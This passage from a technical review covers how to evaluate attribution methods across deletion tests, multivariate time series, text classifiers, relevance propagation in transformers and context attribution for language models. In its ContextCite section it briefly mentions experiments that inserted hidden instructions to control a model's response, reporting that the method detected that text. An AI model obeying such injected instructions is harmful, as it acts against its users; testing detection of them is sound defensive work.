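The rankings agreed only loosely across models. SmoothGrad came last on all five text models but beat integrated gradients on four of the nine image models. BT, a method designed for transformers, did best on all four image transformers but on only one text model. LIME and integrated gradients each did best on two of the other four text models. The order changed even within one family of image models, with integrated gradients leading on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 but not on ResNet-50. Li and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad did poorly on text because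 the right amount of noise is hard to find for word embeddings. They also note that LIME's calculation partly overlaps with the deletion measures.

### Training a text model on masked words

All these tests share the problem of off-distribution inputs, which ROAR avoids only by testing newly trained models. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) adds that retraining can leak the correct label. The choice of words to remove depends on that label, so the new model may learn from the pattern of gaps.

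Training a model once on partly masked text can prepare it to handle missing words. Half of every training batch stays intact. In the other half, a mask token replaces a random share of each text's tokens, anywhere from none to all. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa models trained this way lost no accuracy on intact text, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. When every token was masked, the ordinary models did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer, while the specially trained models did about as well as that rule. In a statistical test of the specially trained models' internal activity, masked texts no longer registered as unusual, with a few exceptions when every token was masked.

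The deletion test then runs on this same model. It masks the top tenth of the tokens, recomputes the attribution on the rest, masks another tenth, and so on. Recomputing helps when a text contains redundant words. The result is the area between the accuracy curve for the attribution and the curve for random masking.

On film reviews, that area was 51.6 per cent for leave-one-out, 31.8 for integrated gradients and 12.2 for the size of the gradient. Gradient times input did worse than random, at −3.7. On bAbI-2, a set of artificial reasoning questions, leave-one-out and integrated gradients both scored about 40. Madsen and colleagues expected leave-one-out to do well, since the model can now cope with masks. But leave-one-out removes words in the same way as the test, so the circularity remains.

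The method works for models trained to fill in masked words, and Madsen and colleagues leave extending it to ordinary text generators for later work. It also doesn't prevent opposite effects from cancelling out or one class from reacting less than another.

### What a report of a deletion test should state

Readers can judge a deletion score only if they know how the tester produced it. A careful report gives:

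- **The set-up:** the unit, the target output and the replacement value, with results for at least one other replacement.
- **The removal:** how many units went, in steps of what size, and whether the tester measured the output after each step or only at the end. If the tester recomputed the attribution along the way, the report should say so.
- **The ranking:** whether it used signed or absolute scores.
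- **The results by class:** the score and the number of inputs for each class, next to the score of a random ranking.
- **Overlap with the method:** whether the attribution method removes units in the same way as the test, or uses the test's replacement value as its reference input.
- **The limits:** the lowest and highest possible scores for each model, if the report compares models or calls a single score high.

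## Time series with several variables

A deletion test treats the readings of a time series as one long list. With several variables, an attribution has to show both which variable mattered and when. A doctor who learns that a prediction depended on the readings from 3 a.m. still needs to know whether to look at the heart rate or the oxygen level.

### The right time step, but nearly every variable

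Ismail and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can do both. They built 70 artificial datasets of tables with 50 variables and 50 time steps. They filled each table with noise or another random process, then made some cells informative, usually by adding 1 to them in one class and subtracting 1 in the other.

The informative cells follow ten layouts. In Middle Box, they form a rectangle in the centre of the table, and in Moving Box the rectangle's position changes from table to table. In Rare Time, most variables are informative, but only for a short period. In Rare Feature, a few variables are informative for most of the recording.

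The researchers trained two kinds of LSTM, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), whose filters slide along the time axis. They applied ten attribution methods to these models and reported results only where a model classified more than 95 per cent of the tables correctly.

To score a map, the researchers selected the highest-scoring cells until these held a given share of the map's total score. Precision is the fraction of the selected score that lies on informative cells. Recall is the fraction of the informative cells' score that the selection includes. For example, if the selected informative cells have a total score of 6, the selected noise cells 4 and the informative cells left out 2, precision is 6/10 and recall is 6/8. They repeated this for different shares and calculated the area under each curve.

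The methods usually found the right time steps but marked nearly every variable in them, whatever its value. When scored on variables alone, they had very high recall and very low precision. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of attribution method. Many of the maps were about as good as random ones.

Ismail and colleagues also ran a deletion test that avoids off-distribution inputs. Because they had generated the background themselves, they could replace the selected cells with fresh values from the same process. Even so, the methods that caused the steepest loss of accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall. With the TCN on the Middle Box dataset, for example, SmoothGrad lowered accuracy faster than DeepSHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference inputs, but DeepSHAP located the informative cells better.

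### The same table treated as an image

The clearest evidence comes from giving the same tables to an ordinary image network, whose filters are small patches that slide over both time and variables. This network's gradient maps highlighted the informative variables within the informative time steps, but the TCN's did not.

In a second comparison, Ismail and colleagues gave the TCN each handwritten digit as 28 variables over 28 time steps, as two variables over 392 steps and as a single series of 784 readings. The maps were easy to read for the single series and harder to read for the other two. The pixels were the same each time, so their arrangement must have made the difference. The evidence for both comparisons is mainly example maps and the distribution of the gradients.

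Ismail and colleagues left the mathematical cause open. In *dCAM*, Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022) give a partial explanation for class activation maps, the forerunners of GradCAM. In a convolutional network for time series, each filter in the first layer covers all the variables at once and returns one number per time step. Everything after that layer has a time axis but no variable axis, so a map computed from the last layer can't show which variable mattered.

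Gradients do go back to the individual variables, but the same structure limits them. Take a single filter that covers one time step and has the weight wᵢ for variable i. Its output is hₜ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢₜ, so by the chain rule

∂f/∂xᵢₜ = wᵢ × ∂f/∂hₜ

The first factor is the same at every time step and doesn't depend on the recording. The second is the same for every variable at that time step. If a filter gives two variables equal weight and a signal appears in only one of them, both still get the same gradient. A real network has many filters, which allow more varied patterns, but each filter still responds to a time step as a whole. An image network's filters respond separately to different groups of variables and can stay inactive where there is only noise.

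If this explanation is right, the gradient may be faithful, because the filter adds the two variables together and a rise in either would have had the same effect on the output. The map is wrong only about where the signal was, which is often what users want to know. The explanation is incomplete, however, because perturbation methods also marked too many variables.

Treating sensor data as an image isn't a general solution. Small filters suit the box layouts because the informative variables are next to each other, but real sensors often have no natural order. Ismail and colleagues warn that image networks may also classify time series less accurately.

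Boniol and colleagues tested a related design in which each first-layer filter processes only one variable. They planted patterns in recordings with ten variables and measured how well the maps located them, where a perfect map scores 1 and a random one scores 0.02. When the patterns themselves identified the class, the maps scored 0.92. When the class depended on whether patterns in two variables occurred at the same time, the network's accuracy was 53 per cent, close to guessing, and its maps scored 0.025. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) also warns that some methods cannot detect features that depend on several variables.

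The paper's own method, dCAM, gives the network the variables in many different orders and checks which variable's position changes the map. Its maps scored 0.43 on the simultaneous patterns, and the network classified every recording correctly. With 100 variables, accuracy fell to 56 per cent and the map score to 0.004. The method also requires a specially built network, so it can't explain a model already in use.

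### Early readings fade in recurrent networks

An LSTM has an additional problem with time. It reads the table one time step at a time and carries a summary forward. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that the gradient for an early reading contains one factor for every later step. Each factor is approximately

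oₛ × (1 − tanh²(cₛ)) × fₛ

where cₛ is the network's memory at step s, and oₛ and fₛ are gates that control how much of the memory the network outputs and keeps. All three parts are at most 1, so the product shrinks as the series gets longer. If each factor were 0.9, the gradient for a reading 50 steps before the end would keep only 0.5 per cent of its strength.

The test tables had 100 variables and 100 time steps. When the signal was in the middle of the table, an LSTM classified 98.6 per cent of them correctly, so it must have used those readings. Yet the overlap between the table's values and the gradient map was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the signal was at the beginning, the LSTM was right only 53.4 per cent of the time, so a blank map may be accurate in that case.

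Their remedy, input-cell attention, gives the network access to all earlier readings at every step, so the gradient has a direct path to them. The overlap for the signal in the middle rose to 0.124, which is still low. Like dCAM, this method changes the network, so it can't fix an attribution for an existing one.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since most methods find the right time steps, Ismail and colleagues proposed using them for that and then looking for the variables separately. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any attribution method:

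1. Compute the attribution map for the intact table.
2. Set all the variables at one time step to zero, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes in all the scores. The total is the time step's relevance. Repeat this for every time step.
3. For the time steps whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one variable at a time to zero and compute its relevance in the same way.
4. Multiply the relevance of the time step by that of the variable to get the score of the cell.

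The table gives the results for the TCN. The first two columns show the area under the precision-recall curve, and the next two show the area under the precision curve.

| Method | Precision-recall, Middle Box | Precision-recall, Moving Box | Precision, Middle Box | Precision, Moving Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 | 0.328 | 0.229 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 | 0.300 | 0.247 |
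| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 | 0.381 | 0.326 |

Rescaling helped the gradient on both layouts, but the rescaled gradient beat DeepSHAP by only about 0.05 on the precision-recall measure. More than 35 per cent of the cells in these layouts are informative, so a map that gave every cell the same score would have a precision above 0.35. Even the rescaled gradient is therefore only slightly better than an uninformative map on Middle Box, and slightly worse on Moving Box. The example maps look much better after rescaling, except those from SmoothGrad. Ismail and colleagues suspect that the noise SmoothGrad adds makes the comparison between two maps unreliable.

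The method is also expensive. For T time steps and N variables, it needs about

T + T × (1 − α) × N

attribution maps, where α is the share of time steps that fall below the threshold. A 50-by-50 table needs 2,550 maps if no step is skipped and 300 if 90 per cent are. That is manageable for gradients, but 300 leave-one-out maps would take 750,000 runs of the model.

A faster version scores each time step once and each variable once, which takes only T + N maps, or 100 here. But its scores can't show how a variable's importance changes over time. Suppose heart rate matters only in the morning and oxygen only in the evening. Both variables and both periods then get high relevance, so all four combinations score highly, including heart rate in the evening.

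All versions set readings to zero, so it is worth trying a second replacement value here too.

### The same methods on images, tables and series

Ismail and colleagues compared networks on the same data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) compare attribution methods across three kinds of data in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They determine the correct attributions from the model itself, by changing one component of the input and recording the change in output.

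Their images are silhouettes of artificial birds, from which they can remove a beak, a wing or another part. The training data already contained birds with missing parts, so removing one doesn't create an off-distribution input. They made time series by tracing each bird's outline and recording the distance from the bird's centre to each point, which gave up to 1,251 readings of a single variable. Their tables have three inputs, each with 101 possible values between 0 and 1, and they intervene by lowering one input by one level.

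The models were a ResNet-50 for the images, a small fully connected network for the tabular data, and MultiRocket with a linear classifier for the series. MultiRocket extracts features from a series with many random filters. The next table shows how closely the attributions overlap with the correct answers, where 1 is perfect. RISE hides many random parts of the input and scores each unit by the model's output when that unit stays visible.

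| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not run |
| Gradient | 0.378 | not run | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not run | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | not run | 0.636 |

Kernel SHAP has the largest drop, but the units it scored also changed with the data. It scored whole regions of the silhouettes, but each reading of the series separately. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that scoring readings separately ignores the strong dependence between neighbouring ones. Two versions of T-SHAP, which scores stretches of a series, reached 0.386 and 0.424.

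The gradient is near-perfect on tables because the correct answer there is the effect of changing one input by 0.01, and a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT instead measure contributions relative to zero.

The results also depend on the measure. On silhouettes, LIME overlapped least with the correct answer but was best at ranking important pixels above unimportant ones (0.932, where 0.5 is chance). The plain gradient ranked pixels no better than chance. LIME scored regions that separate the bird from the background, which is enough to rank pixels well even if it credits the wrong part of the bird.

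Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say they study model-agnostic methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, but they also ran three gradient methods where the model allowed it. Only LIME and Kernel SHAP ran on all three kinds of data, so the study can't show whether gradient methods lose accuracy on time series. Its time series also have only one variable, so it can't test the confusion between time steps and variables.

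In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tested 12 attribution methods, including gradient methods, on convolutional networks trained on six datasets. The data included recordings with several variables. Starting from a recording of zeros, they restored the highest-scoring readings until 90 per cent of the network's predictions matched the original ones.

On a dataset of brain recordings with 144 variables, guided backpropagation needed only 2 per cent of the readings, while integrated gradients needed 63 per cent. On single-variable ECGs the two methods needed 13 and 11 per cent. The 2 per cent result is less impressive because the network for the brain recordings had an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of only about 0.60 on a two-class task, so the readings that determined its predictions may have had little to do with the right answer.

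On another dataset, of recordings with or without an anomaly, all 12 methods needed just 1 per cent of the data restored. The network probably classifies a recording of zeros as normal, so if most recordings are normal, most predictions match before any data is restored. Testers should therefore report how many predictions match at that point.

### Moving the window and swapping variables

Models often read a long recording through a sliding window, so the same reading appears in several overlapping windows. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, checked whether a reading's saliency score stays similar across these windows, relative to the scores of other readings. They took real recordings of one variable, added three noise variables and extra noisy time steps, and placed the recording at the beginning,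 middle or end of the resulting table.

They then used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to compare the order of the scores within the recording. The scores came from leave-one-out, integrated gradients and feature permutation, which replaces a reading with one from another recording. Across the three methods and five datasets, the average τ ranged from −0.03 to 0.48 for a TCN, from −0.11 to 0.32 for a transformer and from 0.48 to 0.95 for an LSTM. The LSTM's scores were mostly concentrated at the last time steps wherever the recording was, so its high τ values don't mean its maps are better.

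A low rank correlation can exaggerate the problem, because readings that hardly matter have nearly equal scores and tiny changes can reorder them. With leave-one-out on the transformer, for example, between 71 and 96 per cent of the top-scoring cells lay within the real recording, although the order of the cells inside it changed almost completely.

Balestra and colleagues also swapped the real variable with one of the noise variables. The correlation was then between 0.07 and 0.68 for the TCN and between 0.04 and 0.54 for the transformer. But they trained separate networks on the original and the swapped data, and retraining alone can change the maps considerably, as the ECG networks with different starting weights showed. A fairer test would compare the swap with a second training run on the original order. Another option is to swap the variables and the matching first-layer weights together,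 which leaves the network's output unchanged. Any method that gives different scores after such a swap has a programming error or depends on random sampling.

### Newer methods

Recent methods for time series try to avoid off-distribution inputs by learning what realistic recordings look like. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder to describe each recording with a few active features out of a large set, then rebuild the recording from them. Training also rewards rebuilt recordings that get the same prediction as the originals from the model being explained. To test a feature, the method switches it off, rebuilds the recording and runs the model again.

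Once trained, TimeSAE needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can explain forecasting models available only as online services. On electricity data, its maps had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.741, compared with 0.719 for TimeX++ and 0.418 for integrated gradients. When the trained explainers were applied to electricity data from another country, the scores fell to 0.641, 0.628 and 0.388. TimeSAE still scored highest, but its score fell slightly more than that of TimeX++ and over three times as much as that of integrated gradients. The paper's claim that TimeSAE's quality falls much less on unfamiliar data therefore doesn't hold for this measure.

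The other main measure is the squared change in the model's output after removing the features marked as relevant. TimeSAE scored highest on three of five real datasets, and CounTS, another recent method, scored highest on the other two. TIMING scored lower than TimeSAE on all five. But the test removes features by switching them off and rebuilding the recording, much as TimeSAE does, so the comparison may favour TimeSAE.

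The TimeSAE paper gives the same two headline results, 0.741 and 2.12, for the electricity data and for an artificial dataset called FreqShapes, so one pair may be a copying error. On ECGs, the "correct" answer is the QRS interval, the sharp spike of each heartbeat. A cardiologist would look there, but the network may have used something else. The main comparisons don't score time steps and variables separately, so they don't show whether TimeSAE solves the problem that Ismail and colleagues found.

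### Testing a method on one's own series

A planted-answer test on data resembling the user's own is more informative than any of these rankings. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a free Python package that generates such data. It adds a pattern, such as a pulse or an oscillation, to a background of noise, a trend or a random walk, and records which cells contain the pattern. Each variable can have its own pattern, and the patterns can occur at the same or different times. The package also calculates how much of an attribution's total score falls on the planted cells.

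The main weakness of testing with a planted pattern is that the network may learn something else. Baer warns that the classes may differ in unintended ways. For example, if only one class contains a large pulse and the user rescales every recording to an average of zero, the pulse lowers all the other readings in its recording. The network can then recognise the class from those readings without looking at the pulse, and an attribution that correctly points to them would get a bad score.

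A test on one's own data could go as follows:

1. Generate recordings with the same length and number of variables as the real ones, and a similar background. Plant patterns in three separate datasets: one with a single informative variable, one where different variables matter at different times, and one where the class depends on two patterns coinciding.
2. Train the same kind of network as the one in use and continue only if it classifies new recordings almost perfectly. Then replace the planted patterns with fresh background. If accuracy stays above chance, the network is using some other clue, and the planted cells aren't a valid answer.
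3. Compute the attributions and score the time steps and the variables separately. For the variables, take only the score within the correct time steps and calculate how much of it falls on the correct variables. If one of 20 variables is informative, a method that can't tell them apart will put about 5 per cent there.
4. Compare the result with random scores and with a map that marks the correct time steps equally for all variables. A method that does no better than this second map can show when something happened, but not in which variable.
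5. If the method fails on variables, score each variable over a whole period as one unit, or try temporal rescaling. Repeat the test with a second replacement value and with networks trained from other starting weights.
6. Return to the real model and the real recordings. Replace the highest-scoring variable during the highlighted period, then replace each of the other variables during the same period. If the change in output is no larger for the highlighted variable, the attribution doesn't justify singling it out. Replacing pairs of variables as well can reveal whether one was standing in for another.

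## Text and language models

Planted-answer tests are easier to set up on text than on sensor readings, because a tester can invent a word that occurs nowhere else in the data and make it determine the label. Such tests exist for text classifiers, but most of the evidence on models that generate text comes from removing parts of their input.

### Planted words and attention weights

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) planted features in photographs and text. They gave the inputs random labels, so that nothing in the original data could predict the labels, and then altered each input according to its new label. A model that classified new inputs well had to be using the alteration.

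The study used photographs of similar bird species and altered those of one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. A good attribution map should put nearly all of its score on the altered area. None of the five methods tested did so consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, but when the altered area covered 40 per cent of the picture, it put only 69 per cent of its score there on average. The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use either to classify a picture.

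Zhou and colleagues edited a collection of 12,000 beer reviews. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews with a positive label, and to "a" in the others. An LSTM then classified over 97 per cent of new reviews correctly. Its attention layer gave each word a share of the total weight when combining the words into a summary. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words but received an average of only 10.3 per cent of the attention over 11 training runs.

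In a second experiment, the articles depended on the label in only one half of each review. When these informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 per cent of the attention, and the uninformative ones received about 12.6 per cent. When they were in the first half, their average share was 15.9 per cent, but the standard deviation between training runs was 25.7 percentage points.

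Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that they do not, because the weights often don't match gradients and very different weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that swapping the weights of a finished model does not show that a model would learn the alternative ones, and that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that the weights are the same whichever output the user asks about, and that they leave out the feed-forward layers, where language models store factual knowledge. Attention can still be useful in practice. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) found that ranking sentences by attention came close to their own method on Llama-3-8B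 but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The low weights in the beer reviews may also arise simply because each position in an LSTM already carries information about its neighbours, so the network can get information about a "the" by attending to the "beer" after it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one part of the network selects some words and another part classifies the review from those words alone. In the first experiment, all but one of these models selected almost exactly the right articles. The exception tended to pick the first few words. In the second experiment, the models also selected useless articles. The design guarantees that the classifier receives only the selected words, but the classifier may still ignore some of them.

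### Single words, pairs and order

Zhou and colleagues did not try gradient or perturbation methods on text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did, using a BERT model and an LSTM. They took three datasets (single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not) and enlarged each by 20 per cent with texts containing invented words such as "#0" and "#1". These words determined the label under one of three rules:

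- **Single word:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Word in context:** the same holds, but only if a third invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the two-word rules, they also put just one of the words into some ordinary texts and left the label unchanged, so the model had to learn the combination. The trained models classified over 99 per cent of new texts with planted words correctly. Models trained only on the original data got 50 per cent of them right, so no other word in those texts could have revealed the label.

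The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets. Precision is the share of planted words among the top-scoring one or two tokens. "Gradient size" is the length of a token's gradient vector. The reference input for integrated gradients was all zeros for the LSTM and mask tokens for BERT.

| Model and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient size | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
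| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| BERT, gradient size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Gradient size was the best method for BERT under the two-word rules and the worst for the LSTM under all three rules. When the rule depended on a single word, gradient times input always found that word on the LSTM but found it less than half the time on BERT. Three methods were perfect on single words with the LSTM, but those results show little about how the methods handle pairs.

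Pairs are harder partly because the method has to rank two tokens above all the ordinary words. Gradient size on the LSTM scored just over 0.5, the score a method gets if it finds only one word of each pair. On the toxicity comments, a user would have had to read down to the 13th token in the ranking, on average, to see both words of an ordered pair.

Labels that depend on word order add a further difficulty. A text with "#0" before "#1" has the opposite label from one with "#1" before "#0", although both contain the same words. The order determines the label, but a list of word scores has no entry for order. Methods with signed scores may also rank the second word last, because that word would have favoured the other label if it had come first.

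The details of how a method was applied mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of a token's gradient, instead of taking its length, cut the precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel. With integrated gradients on whole film reviews, precision for single words on BERT was 0.99 with mask tokens as the reference, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens. On single sentences, padding tokens did slightly better than mask tokens. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 made almost no difference.

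Bastings and colleagues recommend using gradient size to check whether a simple combination of words decides a BERT model's output. That advice may not extend to ordinary predictions. When Madsen and colleagues ran a deletion test on film reviews, gradient size did far worse than leave-one-out on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. A planted word decides the label alone or together with one other word, while the evidence in a real review is usually spread over many words. Each result in the table also comes from a single training run per dataset.

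### Relevance propagation through attention

Relevance propagation needs a sharing rule for every operation in the network, and the basic rule assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs multiplied by fixed weights. Attention and layer normalisation in transformers do not work that way. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every token it can read from, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 (a step called softmax), multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the products. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers to a standard size.

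The softmax is a problem because every weight depends on all the scores. If all N scores are 0, each weight is still 1/N, so part of the output cannot be attributed to any score. Multiplying weights by values is also a problem because both depend on the input, and the basic rule does not specify how to divide the relevance between them.

Layer normalisation causes the largest loss. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output almost unchanged, and gradient times input, summed over the inputs, measures the effect of increasing them all in proportion. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that the share of relevance that survives is

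ε / (ε + variance)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

Their repair treats the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants during the backward pass. Each layer is then a weighted sum again, and ordinary gradient times input gives the relevances. This requires only small code changes and no extra computing time. However, no relevance flows through the attention scores, so a word gets no credit for redirecting the model's attention to another word.

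Achtibat and colleagues keep that route open. They treat layer normalisation as Ali and colleagues do, but split the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value. The weight's half then passes through the softmax to the attention scores by the rule

R(score i) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where xᵢ is the attention score, sᵢ is the weight it produces and Rᵢ is the relevance that reached that weight.

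Suppose an attention layer reads from two tokens with values 4 and 2. Their attention scores are 1.6 and 0.5, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5, and it receives a relevance of 3.5.

| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.19 | 3.91 |
| Ali and colleagues | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 |
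| Achtibat and colleagues | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 1.96 |

Gradient times input assigns more relevance in total than there was to distribute. The modified method of Ali and colleagues preserves the total exactly. Under the rules of Achtibat and colleagues, the softmax absorbs the missing 1.54 as a kind of hidden bias, but the scores show that attention to token 1 raised the output, because token 1 has the larger value, and that attention to token 2 lowered it.

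The equal split is a convention, and its result can depend on how a programmer writes the calculation. If a product of three factors counts as one operation, each factor gets a third of the relevance. If the program first multiplies two of them and then multiplies the result by the third, the shares are a quarter, a quarter and a half. Both versions compute the same function, so the rule violates implementation invariance.

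*Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that the existing LRP rules ignore positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order, and that this also breaks conservation. The omission could matter for rules like the ordered pair. Software can also differ from the published method. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations used special rules to pass relevance through the attention blocks but left out the feed-forward blocks.

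Achtibat and colleagues compared their rules with other methods in a deletion test, using a version of the degradation score. The first three columns below show this score for a vision transformer on photographs and for LLaMa 2-7b on film reviews and on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. The scores are comparable only within a column. The last column shows how often the top-scoring token lay within the correct answer to a reading question for the language model Mixtral 8x7b. AtMan is a perturbation method that suppresses tokens inside the attention layers.

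| Method | Photographs | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 |
| Ali and colleagues | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Achtibat and colleagues | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

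The new rules came first in every column, but for different reasons on photographs and text. On photographs, Achtibat and colleagues used an extra rule that suppresses noise. Adding it to Ali and colleagues' method raised that method's score from 2.53 to 6.06, so the treatment of attention contributed very little. They didn't use the extra rule on text, where the difference between the two methods comes mainly from how they treat attention and similar operations.

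The comparison with perturbation methods is weaker because AtMan was the only one tested on text. Kernel SHAP required too much compute for large language models, and the comparison did not include ordinary leave-one-out. The reading questions measure only plausibility.

### Tracing generated text to its sources

Someone who asks a language model about a set of documents may want to know which sentences led to a statement in its response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this context attribution. They distinguish sentences that caused a statement from sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence caused the error but does not support it. If the model answers from memory, no sentence should get a high score. ContextCite, their method, works as follows:

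1. Split the documents into sentences and choose the statement to explain.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half. Run the model on the rest and record the probability p that it assigns to the original statement. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the results from the sentences present.
4. Use the weights of the formula as the attribution scores.

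The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was not, wᵢ is its score and b is a constant. The logarithm is there because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can take any value.

In one example, the documents contain 98 sentences but ContextCite uses only 32 random removals. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 results, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to 0. This works if only a few sentences matter, as was usually the case in the summaries and answers Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined.

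Random removal also helps with redundancy. Suppose two documents contain the same fact, and the model's output includes it if at least one of them is present. Leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. With random removals, the output always includes the fact when the first document is present, and half the time when it is absent. Ignoring the logarithm and the penalty, each document scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But the advantage shrinks quickly with more copies. With five, each scores only 1/16, and the penalty may reduce such small scores to 0.

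Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and a collection of news articles to summarise. With 32 removals, it consistently matched or beat attention, gradient size, similarity of meaning between sentence and statement, and leave-one-out. They measured how much the statement's log-probability dropped when the highest-scoring sentences were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effect of further random removals. A good result on the second measure is less surprising, because the method is fitted to predict that effect.

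The experiments on hidden instructions come closer to a planted-answer test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted text designed to control the response, and ContextCite ranked it first more than 95 per cent of the time. The conditions were favourable, because a successful attack has one strong cause.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept leave-one-out and made it cheaper. They combined several ways of saving time:

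- **Reusing calculations:** removing a sentence does not affect the model's calculations for the text before it. Storing these halves the work in theory and made the method 1.6 times faster in practice.
- **Scoring paragraphs first:** for ten paragraphs, one can remove each in turn, keep the two with the largest effect and score only the sentences in those two.
- **Using a smaller model:** a small model from the same family reads the large model's response and supplies the scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88.
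- **Screening with a smaller model:** the small model discards most of the sentences and the large one scores the rest.

Combining these approximations can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so attributing a response takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. The approximations still recovered the most important sources better than attention, gradient size and similarity of meaning did.

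Liu and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by agreement with exact leave-one-out, which misses repeated facts, so a method that agreed with it perfectly would miss them too. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. Facts repeated within a paragraph would make the joint effect larger than the sum, so such repetition was probably rare in that dataset. The correlation does not rule out repetition across paragraphs, which is likely when several web pages report the same news.

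### Explaining real failures

Benchmarks with planted words or known sources don't measure how often an attribution explains a mistake that a language model makes by itself. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 926 failures of small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and use of digital tools. The inputs ranged from an average of about 50 tokens for instruction following to more than 12,000 for tool use.

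Tan and colleagues used a contrastive target, which is the raw score of the first wrong token minus that of an alternative that would have led to a correct response. Four language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals. Tan and colleagues then computed attribution scores with the rules from *AttnLRP*. In one case, the user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the request should have counted against the comma, but it did so only in a larger model.

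Only 17 to 41 per cent of failures, depending on the benchmark, reached this stage by having a clear wrong token, a suitable alternative and a large enough difference between the two tokens' raw scores. On the instruction and tool tasks, the usual obstacle was that Tan and colleagues could find no single token that corrected the failure.

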